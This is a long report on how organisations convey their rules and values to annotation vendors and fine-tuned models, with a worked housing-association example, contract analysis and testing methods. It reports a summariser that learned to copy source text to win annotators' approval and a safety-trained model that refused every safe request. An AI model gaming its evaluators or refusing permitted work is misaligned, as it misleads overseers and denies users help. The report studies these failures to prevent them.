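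After training on 60,000 labels, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summary 55% of the time for posts and 60% of the time for articles.

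Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Copying is also quick to check, so annotators who looked mainly for copied sentences could work faster.

Scale's quality control was unlikely to catch this. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators, then tested whether freelancers matched them on hidden items where the group had agreed. It only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own. When the researchers checked afterwards, two annotators chose the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher did so 38% of the time. The 38% is uncertain by about five points, so the gap could be chance, but annotators who shared a misreading of the task would produce the same pattern.

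The problem could not be detected from the 96% win rate either, because the same vendor's annotators had supplied the training labels and judged the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A housing association would run the same risk if it let its vendor's annotators judge the finished assistant.

Another accident happened in a related task, in which annotators chose the most cheerful continuation of a story and were told to mark sexually explicit text very low. One night a coding error reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only explicit text. The annotators had no way to raise the alarm, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a run, much as Toyota's workers can stop the production line.

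### Closer contact in 2020

Several of the same researchers tried again the next year. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe a different order of work:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators and discussed where they disagreed. Only then did they write instructions for a larger group.
2. New annotators did paid training, in which they could see at once which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs, and why.
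3. During the project, annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and sometimes had video calls with the researchers about disagreements.
4. The researchers labelled some of the same pairs from time to time and compared the results.

They still recruited partly through Scale but trained the annotators themselves. They paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons each annotator completed, although annotators had to meet a minimum speed to stay on. In the instructions, they listed six qualities in rough order of importance and acknowledged that annotators would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback.

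The percentages from the two years are not directly comparable, since guessing would produce 25% agreement with four summaries to choose from and 50% with two. The table corrects for this in the same way as kappa, assuming each option is equally likely.

| Who is compared | 2019, Reddit: agreement | 2019: corrected | 2020: agreement | 2020: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
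| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

In 2019, annotators agreed with researchers about a third as well as researchers agreed with each other. In 2020, annotators agreed with researchers at least as well as researchers agreed with each other. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of items, because the 77% agreement rate applies to one type of comparison and the estimate for the whole training set was 73%. The researchers also left out pairs on which someone had no preference, used larger models and collected labels in batches instead of continuously. Closer contact with annotators probably explains much of the improvement, but the comparison was not controlled.

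When the 2020 researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%. Much of what had looked like a difference in taste therefore went away, though some of them may have just given in.

The 2020 project also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. For news articles, annotators again preferred the opening three sentences to the dataset's reference summaries, but this time the researchers checked by hand and generally agreed. Some of the apparent misreading in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgement of poor summaries. For Reddit posts, the new annotators rated simple copying poorly, which suggests that they understood what the researchers wanted.

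OpenAI also kept in touch with the annotators for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the 19 who answered a survey appreciated the level of communication, though the survey came from the people who gave them work.

### Safety rules and the model that refused everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to follow a detailed policy on dangerous requests, which sorted them into ones to refuse firmly, ones to decline with sympathy and ones to answer. The paper gives an example of annotators still relying on their own assumptions when instructions were incomplete. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

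The labels for the main comparison came from annotators who knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for several months. They collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The first model trained with their labels refused every safe request in the test set, and so had a perfect safety score.

The instructions had asked for diverse responses without specifying how often a safe request should be paired with a refusal as a bad answer. Only a third of the safe requests were. Across the safety data, refusals were labelled as good answers three times as often as they were labelled as bad ones. This data made up just 1% of what the reward model learned from, but it was enough to bias the model towards refusals. The researchers manually added a refusal as a bad answer to every safe request and trained again.

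Every label in the first batch may have been correct. The fault was in the choice of responses to rate, so neither kappa nor hidden test pairs would have revealed it. The housing association could have the same problem. If its data contains many disputes where the best answer is to decline to predict, and few repair questions where declining to help is clearly wrong, the assistant may decline too often. A developer can check for this by counting how often each kind of answer appears as the better one and how often as the worse one.

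### Scoring the rules directly

In response, Mu and colleagues stopped turning the safety rules into preference labels. They broke the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. They then set out which combinations were ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. During training, a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a short formula adds the results to the ordinary reward:

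R_total = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here R is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of these probabilities (or a combination of them), and each w is a weight. To choose the weights, the researchers generate responses that follow or break the rules in known ways, and minimise the average over pairs of

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

This is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher.

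Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to an answer that says "you will win" and 0.4 to one that explains the complaints procedure. The grading model puts the probability that each answer predicts the outcome at 0.9 and 0.05. With a weight of −3 on that probability, the totals are 1.2 − 2.7 = −1.5 and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the answer explaining the procedure scores higher by 1.75. If the first answer instead says "complaints like yours usually fail", with the same reward, and the grading model fails to classify this as a prediction and gives it 0.05 too, the totals are 1.05 and 0.25, so the forbidden answer scores higher.

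The method therefore depends on checking the grading model against people who know the rules. The researchers labelled 518 responses and adjusted the grading model's prompts until its grades matched their labels well. The largest grading model was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

Researchers who knew the policy then judged answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
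|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With annotators' safety labels, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule scores | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The combined score weights the two columns before it equally. A client that considers a forbidden answer much worse than a needless refusal would prefer the model trained on annotators' labels.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits rules people can state clearly and judge easily. It would probably work for the ban on predictions, if the officers label enough borderline cases. It would be harder to use for a rule against condescending answers.

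### IBM's conduct guide

In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) at IBM trained a model for an imagined staff chatbot. They used the company's 46-page conduct guide, which contains 306 enforceable policies. IBM had already adopted the guide for its staff, whereas OpenAI's researchers were working on their own policies.

The researchers extracted questions, answers and topics from the guide and had other language models generate 100,000 examples from them, because training on the text itself would teach a model the guide's vocabulary but not how to apply the policies. About 76,000 examples remained for training after they removed badly formed ones and set some aside for testing. An even spread would give about 250 examples per policy, but the researchers say that generated data does not guarantee coverage.

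They propose checking for gaps with a map of the people, organisations and relationships in the guide. Every term on the map should appear at least once in the data. A rule against working for a competitor, for example, is useless to a model that cannot identify the competitors. The check would reveal a missing subject, but not a policy that the generating model got wrong.

They also wrote short scenarios that obeyed a policy, broke it or left out a fact needed to decide, and used these to generate more. Scenarios like these would suit the housing association, because officers could write a few about each rule without knowing anything about how models are trained.

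For the audit, people wrote difficult prompts and compared the trained model with an untrained version. If both followed the policy, the prompt was too easy. If neither did, the model needed more or better data. If the untrained model gave the better answer, the training data had probably done harm. This is a sensible way to separate what the training added from what the model could already do. But Achintalwar and colleagues give sample answers and no overall compliance rate, and a few examples can't show much about compliance with 306 policies.

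One of the samples is also debatable. An employee asks how to plan time between work at IBM and volunteering on open-source software, and what to be careful about. The untrained model warns against letting the volunteering affect work, while the trained model tells the employee to consult and follow IBM's guidelines on open-source participation. Achintalwar and colleagues consider the second answer clearly better. It is more faithful to the policy, but an employee who wanted a plan might not find it more helpful. The staff who maintain the guide would be the right people to settle this, but the account does not describe them reviewing the answers or the training examples.

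### A broadcaster's principles

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a public broadcaster, started from a much shorter document, its AI principles, which cover matters such as accuracy, bias and openness. In *ABC Align*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo write questions and answers based on news articles, then rewrite each answer twice, once to fit the principles better and once to go against them. They used the resulting 897 samples to train two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

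The principles mostly describe how the broadcaster should behave, so GPT-4-turbo had to interpret them heavily. In the accuracy principle, for example, the broadcaster promises that staff will be accountable for content made with AI. The principle does not define an accurate answer, so GPT-4-turbo had to supply its own definition. The prompt included two question-and-answer pairs that people at the broadcaster had reviewed. Seneque and colleagues explain that having editorial staff label even a small sample would take significant resources.

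The tests could not show whether this interpretation was right. The researchers used two public benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, as substitutes for the principles. TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias as US regulators define it. The researchers also trained the models on a general-purpose preference dataset of the same size.

| Test and model | Improvement with the broadcaster's data | Improvement with general data |
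|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| BBQ, Llama | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| BBQ, Mistral | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The improvements are relative to each model before fine-tuning. Only one of the four comparisons clearly favours the broadcaster's data, and even that gain may come from the quality of the writing or the use of news articles rather than from the principles.

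Both models also assigned a higher probability to the "aligned" answers than to the "unaligned" ones before any fine-tuning. Seneque and colleagues take this as a sign that the original training may already have achieved similar results. They left tests of the broadcaster's own standards to future work, so it is not known how much of those standards' meaning the models learned.

### Google's model for its own engineers

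Google took a different approach and trained a model mostly on records of what its engineers do. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, describe a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens (pieces of text) from the company's internal work. Some examples pair a reviewer's comment on code with the change that resolved it, and others pair an error with the edit that fixed it. For later training, the team used expert-reviewed records of engineers accepting, rejecting or rewriting the model's suggestions.

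In this case, the people who hold the standards also produce the data, so no vendor has to guess what counts as a good change. In September 2025, 29,000 developers used either the customised model or ordinary Gemini for seven working days, without being told which.

| Measure | Change with the customised model |
|---|---|
| Rounds of conversation needed | −23% |
| Share of suggested code blocks accepted | +4.5% |
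| Share of accepted code surviving in final submissions | +17% |

The survival figure is the most convincing because it depends on what engineers kept after further work. However, the test was not perfectly blind, since some developers in the comparison group noticed that their assistant had become worse and looked for ways to get the customised model back. They had evidently used it before, so habit may have helped its results. Google is also reporting on its own product.

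The team's mistakes are at least as useful to other organisations. It first trained the finished Gemini model further, which badly damaged the model's general skills. On one test of writing code from plain-language requests, the score fell from 74.6% to 36.3%. Starting from an earlier version and mixing in some of Gemini's original training data brought the score back to 70.3%. The team also found that public benchmarks and automatic tests missed much of what mattered to developers, so it tracked the code developers accepted.

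The association could collect similar data by recording how officers edit the assistant's drafts. If an officer deletes "complaints like yours usually fail", the draft and the edited version form a preference pair from someone who knows the rule. But edits also record bad habits. If hurried officers often leave out deadlines, the model will learn to do the same, and few landlords have anything like Google's code reviews and automatic tests to catch such mistakes.

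### What outside suppliers have published

None of these projects had an outside firm train the finished model for a client. In commercial fine-tuning, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the client typically prepares the data, while the provider trains and hosts the model. Under that arrangement, the client or a consultancy it hires has to turn the rules into examples.

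Suppliers publish more about their services than about results. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a report on two models from the developer AI21, says that the models follow a default business code of conduct with 60 tenets, and that AI21 works with customers to match the models' behaviour to their own practices. A customer that says nothing about a subject will get AI21's rule on it. The report gives no customer's results. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey, lists firms that sell data or fine-tuning services to businesses, but it gives no outcomes either.

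Suppliers have a reason to publicise successes and keep failures quiet. The copied summaries became public because OpenAI, the client in that project, published them as research. Published cases therefore can't show how often outside suppliers fail, and neither can the press investigations of data vendors.

### How closely the rule-holders worked with the data

The projects differ most in how the people who held the standards dealt with whoever produced the data.

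| Project | Contact | Check against the rule-holders' view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | Short instructions and about 100 examples, sent through a vendor | Sample of labels, after the fact |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Direct training, questions and feedback | Repeated comparison of labels |
| OpenAI safety labels | Detailed guidelines and regular audits | Blind judging by researchers |
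| OpenAI rule scores | Researchers wrote the statements and labelled 518 responses | Blind judging by researchers |
| IBM | Researchers supplied starting examples and models wrote the rest | Sample answers, no overall rate |
| ABC | A model received the principles and two reviewed answers | None specific to the broadcaster |
| Google | Engineers produced the data through their work | What engineers accepted and kept |

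Neither IBM nor the ABC reports a failure like OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that they lost little. They had the least contact and also did the least to find out what they had lost. OpenAI found its failures by comparing labels with the researchers' own or by testing the finished model against the policy.

The strongest evidence for the value of close contact with annotators is the change at OpenAI between 2019 and 2020. Close contact was not enough in the safety project, where annotators with months of experience still produced data that made a model refuse everything. Talking to annotators helps them judge a response as the client would, but someone also has to review the whole dataset and train a trial model early enough to fix the problems it reveals.

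The order of work from 2020 would be the easiest thing for the housing association to copy. Its officers would label and discuss some answers before the consultancy wrote any guidelines, then spend an hour a week answering annotators' questions, if the vendor lets them talk to the annotators.

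## Contracts, procurement rules and standards: what they require a supplier to prove

The officers' weekly hour with the annotators may end after the first missed deadline unless the contract requires it. The contract also determines what the vendor must prove to get paid, and therefore what it will bother to check. Most laws, procurement rules and standards require a supplier to prove something about its data, security or working methods, but very few require it to prove that it has understood the client.

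### Why a contract always has gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward used to train an AI system to a contract between two people. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that no contract can cover every situation. The parties cannot foresee every case, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes one side notices a gap and keeps quiet because raising it would give away something valuable. For example, a vendor may know that "briefly" is too vague to label but not mention it while bidding, because a careful bid would cost more.

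People fill many of these gaps with what lawyers call implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it because she knows that her employer or a court would blame her for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

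Annotators supply implied terms too. They will reject an answer that insults the tenant without being told to. But they could not infer that "complaints like yours usually fail" is forbidden, because many advice services would allow it, and a court probably couldn't either. The housing association should therefore spend most of its drafting time on the rules that differ from ordinary practice.

### Paying for what is easy to count

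A contract can also make matters worse by rewarding the wrong thing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative thinking. For an annotation vendor, the measured task might be the number of labels and the unmeasured one the care that goes into applying the client's rules. If the supplier puts some effort into both, the best payment per unit of measured output is

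α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the client of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The supplier's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

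Labels can be counted exactly, so σ² is 0 and the denominator is 1. Suppose extra effort on volume is worth £10 to the association and C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.8, so the two tasks compete strongly for the annotators' time. If extra care is also worth £10, the association should pay only 10 − 10 × 0.8 = £2 for volume. If care is worth £12.50, it should pay nothing for volume. Better measurement of volume would not change either result, because the count is already exact.

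A bonus for agreement can have the same effect as a bonus for volume. Annotators can raise their kappa by choosing the shorter answer, which takes less effort than thinking about what the officers want.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. This assumes people will do some work willingly without a bonus, which is plausible for annotators paid by the hour, as in OpenAI's 2020 project. It is less plausible for a vendor on a fixed fee, which makes more profit the fewer hours it works.

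Two other findings are more useful to a client. Manufacturers that pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully, and it helps to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The association could pay one group per item to check appeal deadlines and another by the hour to judge brevity and predictions.

### What a 98% threshold allows

Annotation vendors commonly promise a level of accuracy. The vendors in India that Wang and colleagues studied delivered about 98% accuracy, measured against their own reading of the guidelines. A client could require measurement against its officers' labels instead, but a single overall figure would still leave out a lot.

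Suppose a batch contains 1,000 pairs, and in 15 of them the worse answer contains a line like "complaints like yours usually fail". The annotators get all 15 wrong and everything else right. The batch is 98.5% accurate by the officers' own standard, so it passes, even though the vendor got every case wrong on the hardest part of the association's most important rule. A threshold protects that rule only if it applies to each rule separately and the check includes enough difficult cases.

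### European rules and the data-quality standard

The EU's AI Act has detailed requirements for training data, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Article 10 requires the provider to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also manage labelling properly and set out its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. Setting out assumptions could help prevent specification loss, because a client who read "we take a prediction to mean an explicit statement such as 'you will win'" could object. But the duty does not require the provider to show the assumptions to the client for approval.

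These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a client should check when they take effect before relying on them. An assistant that only answers tenants' questions would probably not be high-risk anyway.

Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

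Hardly any client project would come near that limit. Even if training the original model took only 10²³ operations, a third of that would be about 3.3 × 10²². Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes roughly 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 70,000 times less. The test is easy to apply, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the experiments on bad career advice, about 295 examples were enough to do serious harm.

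The EU also publishes model clauses that public bodies can choose to use when they buy AI. The clauses, updated in 2025, turn the Act's duties into contract terms, with a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning, including measures such as accuracy and completeness, and how the work is managed. Saeeda and colleagues found that car makers and their suppliers often use it alongside their own protocols. A vendor that follows the standard can show that its labeling process is orderly, but an orderly process can still consistently apply a rule that doesn't match what the client wanted, such as an 80-word limit.

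### Values in US federal contracts

The US government has gone further than most buyers by writing values into its contracts for language models. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required the models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the executive order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy. Agencies must include terms on the two principles in every new order for a language model, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

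Agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests and, if the vendor did not develop the model, details of changes such as fine-tuning. Vought acknowledges that resellers and integrators usually know less about a model than its developer does, and tells agencies to take this into account. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The criticism is fair, because a vendor that misunderstands neutrality will probably repeat the mistake in its own test.

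The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, contains a clause that has applied since May. The clause requires a contractor to repair systematic bias that the government identifies, at no extra cost, and to check every year that the system still complies. If the contractor fails to correct a breach in time, the department can withhold payment. A contractor that fine-tunes another company's model must also explain, on request, what it changed and how this is likely to affect the model's behaviour.

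But the clause also shows how a client's values can change as officials restate them:

| Document | What happens when information is uncertain | What neutrality means |
|---|---|---|
| Vought's memorandum, December 2025 | The model acknowledges the uncertainty | Developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless users prompt them or can readily see them |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | The system gives accurate outputs "with documented limitations" | The system does not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default |

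The letter repeats the memorandum's wording in its definitions, but the contract clause does not. A contractor could satisfy the clause's definition of truth-seeking by listing the model's weaknesses in a manual, even if the model answers questions with uncertain answers in complete confidence. The clause's definition of neutrality, by contrast, is broader than the memorandum's. The memorandum is mainly about what developers intend, while the clause also covers unintended bias. The department may have wanted both changes, but a contractor who reads only the clause would not know about them.

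The clause also leaves unclear whether the contractor or the government writes the bias tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". If the contractor writes them, the government will be approving a test of the contractor's interpretation. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, but their contracts replace the government's contracting officer with the contractor's representatives. The summary of a subcontractor's annual check therefore goes to the contractor, who may share the subcontractor's misunderstanding.

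The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, proposed a stronger check. The March 2026 draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government test the system at any time with its own benchmarks and did not require it to show them to the contractor. A supplier that hasn't seen the benchmarks cannot train a model to pass them. No other term in these documents lets the client test the finished system against its own reading of its values, using a test the supplier has not seen.

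The draft would also have strictly limited human access to government data. This is sensible for security, but it can make labelling harder, because annotators can't tell a tenant from a caseworker if a vendor removes everything about who asked a question.

After industry objected to parts of the draft, GSA published a narrower version in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the new version gave separate duties to four kinds of company, including the integrator, which adapts a model for a particular use. The revision also required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach of the two principles before charging it termination costs.

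The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). In the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) says the final clause combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power, and a housing association does not have it.

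The documents differ most in what they require about the client's values:

| Document | Data quality | Security | Process | Match with the client's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Relevant, representative data with few errors | Protection against attack | Managed labelling, stated assumptions | No check by the client |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Measures such as accuracy and completeness | Not its main subject | Managed production of data | None |
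| Vought's memorandum | Summary of the model or data | No specific test | Use policy, user guidance, feedback route | Vendor's own bias tests, if the agency requests them |
| Department of Energy clause | Description of data handling | Description of controls | Notice of changes, yearly check | Bias tests of unclear authorship, and repairs at the government's request |
| GSA's March draft | No threshold | Limits on human access, incident reports within 72 hours | Access to a major new model for 30 days before the switch, with reasonable effort | The government's own undisclosed benchmarks |

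### A form for agreeing what labels mean

None of these rules helps a client explain its wishes to an annotator. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two documents for this purpose, partly in response to the interviews on driving data. The first is a negotiation card, which the parties complete together for each dataset before annotation begins. The paper's example is an automatic braking system, with a car maker as the client, a supplier that builds the system and an annotation vendor. The housing entries here are invented.

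| Field on the card | Braking system | Housing association |
|---|---|---|
| What the system and model are for | Miss nobody within 50 metres; tell pedestrians from riders, because they move at different speeds | Help tenants without discouraging a good complaint |
| Where it will work, and what the data must include | Dense city centres; at least 15% e-scooter users and 10% wheelchair users | Questions from tenants and caseworkers, including disputes |
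| Ethical and legal limits | Blur faces and number plates before annotators see them | Remove tenants' names but keep the type of user |
| Tools, categories and delivery | A person pushing a scooter is a pedestrian; 1,000 frames a week | A definition of "prediction"; a column for the type of user |
| Quality checks and feedback | Over 99% of road users found; over 95% precision in telling pedestrians from riders; weekly audit and call | Hidden pairs labelled by officers; a weekly hour for questions |
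| Who controls the guidelines | The supplier's data team lead approves every change; each batch records its version | The officers approve every change |

The second document is a set of short rules, each with the form "When [something happens], in [a context], the annotator shall [do something], with [a limit]." Each rule has an identifier, a reason, a test, a visual example, a link to the part of the card it serves, and a label marking it as a standard case, an edge case or an exception. One rule in the braking example requires annotators to ignore a figure that appears only as a reflection, because reflections make the car brake unnecessarily.

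A rule for the housing association might be: "If an answer about any dispute with the association states how similar complaints usually end, the annotator shall mark it as a prediction, even if the statement is true." The rule would also give the reason for the ban, which should help annotators recognise phrases it does not quote, such as "most tenants in your position don't win".

The evidence for the method is thin. Peng and colleagues took the 18 types of annotation error from the driving interviews, with their 44 root causes, and judged that the card could address 29 causes and the rules 18, with some overlap. Every type of error had at least one cause that the documents addressed, but problems such as tired annotators remained. No annotators used the documents, so nobody knows whether they would produce better labels. The researchers acknowledge that their judgement may be biased and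 that the method needs testing outside the car industry.

The example has two weaknesses. The card and the rules require an annotator who sees an unblurred face to flag the image for review, but the researchers' table of errors and remedies has the annotator blur the face. The slip is small, but it shows that even people who specialise in this problem can change a rule while restating it. More seriously, the supplier controls the guidelines and joins the weekly calls, while the car maker does neither. In the housing project, this arrangement would let the consultancy decide what "prediction" means. The form is still worth using, provided the client's own staff control it.

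### A clause for the housing association

A clause in the contract between the association and its consultancy could require a match with the officers' judgement. A lawyer would need to adapt this draft:

> **Following the client's rules.** (a) The Supplier shall apply the Rules as the Client's housing officers apply them. (b) The officers will label a set of test items, including difficult cases under each Rule. The Client will hide these items in the work and will not identify them to the Supplier or its subcontractors. (c) A batch passes only if, for each Rule separately, the rate at which its labels match the officers' labels is at most five percentage points below the rate at which two officers match each other. Agreement between annotators does not count as a match. (d) If the guidelines do not settle a case, the Supplier shall refer it to the Client, who will answer within three working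 days. (e) The Supplier shall not add to, shorten or reword the guidelines without the Client's written approval, and shall record which version each batch follows. (f) The Supplier shall correct a failed batch free of charge. If the Client changes a Rule, it will pay for relabelling at the rate in the Schedule. (g) The Supplier shall include these terms in every subcontract. Test results shall go directly to the Client.

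The five points are a judgement, not a figure from research. The comparison with a second officer matters more, because it would be unfair to expect annotators to match the officers 95% of the time if the officers match each other only 85% of the time.

| Problem | Would the clause catch it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces "briefly" with "under 80 words" | Yes, when the officers see the new wording, or when test items include deadlines |
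| Annotators accept "complaints like yours usually fail" | Yes, if the test items include such phrases |
| Annotators secretly use a chatbot | Only if the chatbot misapplies a rule |
| The officers disagree about a rule | Partly: a low match between officers reveals it, but someone still has to decide |
| The file has no column for the type of user | No, because every label can be correct |
| The data contains too few examples of needless refusals | No, for the same reason |
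| The trained model pastes in the whole tenancy agreement | No, because this appears only after training |

The missing column belongs in the delivery requirements. The last two problems need a review of the whole dataset and an acceptance test of the finished model.

The clause also creates work for the association. If the officers miss their three-day deadline, annotators will either sit idle or start guessing, and the consultancy will be able to reasonably blame the missed deadline in either case.

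### Whether a detailed contract freezes the rules

Suppliers can object that a client learns what it wants during the project, so a detailed contract fixes the rules too early. The driving interviews support this objection. One quality expert told Saeeda and colleagues that with unusual cases, "the more you try to pin them down", the more exceptions appear.

Contract theory supports part of this objection. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that leaving a contract incomplete can be the better choice when both sides expect to know more later. The parties can plan to renegotiate, or let a better-informed third party fill the gaps. But once a vendor has trained its annotators and labelled half of the data, it is expensive to replace, so it can charge a lot for a change. The original contract sets the terms for that bargaining, which is why the draft clause refers to a rate for relabelling.

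Changes made during the work also make targets harder to enforce. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that homeowners often alter their plans during building work. This may explain why few of their contracts penalize late completion, since the builder could blame any delay on the changes. Similarly, a vendor could blame a failed batch on a rule that changed halfway through. If each batch records its version of the guidelines, the association can judge the work by the rules that applied at the time.

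For each order, GSA's March draft let the two sides revise the terms on data rights, privacy, portability and notice of model changes, but not the neutrality principles or the government's right to run its own tests.

The objection therefore justifies leaving the final meaning of "briefly" out of a contract, but it does little to justify leaving out who decides that meaning, how quickly they must answer and who pays when it changes. Large clients can sometimes manage without such terms because a vendor that wants next year's business will help anyway, as the Argentine annotation company did with its biggest customer. A housing association that buys one assistant has no next order to offer, so it depends much more on the contract.

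## Tests of whether the finished model follows the client's values

The housing association has to test the finished model as well as check the labels under the draft clause, because correct labels can still produce an assistant that refuses too often or pastes in the whole tenancy agreement. The methods below compare the model's answers, its decisions or its training data with what the client wants. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers steered with written instructions, or from AI developers' public specifications. None of these studies checked whether a test caught a misunderstanding by an outside firm that had trained a model for a client.

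### Cases that the supplier never sees

The most direct test uses the client's own questions and its own staff's judgement. For the association, it would work like this:

1. Officers collect real questions from tenants and caseworkers, and add some difficult ones for each rule.
2. They keep the questions away from the consultancy and its subcontractors.
3. The finished model answers them. If the supplier hosts the model, its logs will contain the questions, so the association should use each set only once.
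4. Two officers judge each answer separately, without knowing which version of the model wrote it.
5. They count failures separately for each rule and each type of user.

Judgements like these can reveal a loss that nobody would notice by reading the instructions. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) asked 16 university students to write instructions for a model that moderates comments on a campus forum or a restaurant review site. After each ten-minute task, the students labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's. When the students used an ordinary editor, the average F1 score was only 0.56. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were problematic with the share of problematic comments that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. With four students' final instructions, the model labelled all 20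 comments the same way as it did with the default text they had started from. The students wrote their instructions without an intermediary, so a client that writes its own instructions needs this test too.

A single pass rate can conceal the failure that matters. Suppose tenants ask nine in ten of the questions, and the association draws its test cases in the same proportion:

| Who asked | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
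|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 270 | 267 | 98.9% |
| Caseworkers | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Everyone | 300 | 279 | 93% |

If the contract requires 90% overall, this model passes, although it fails caseworkers more than half the time. If the model behaved the same way on a test with 150 cases from each group, the overall rate would be 69%. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, so the contract should set a threshold for each group. Even an excellent model will lose some marks where the officers disagree with each other.

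### How many cases are enough

If a model breaks a rule in a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent cases reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

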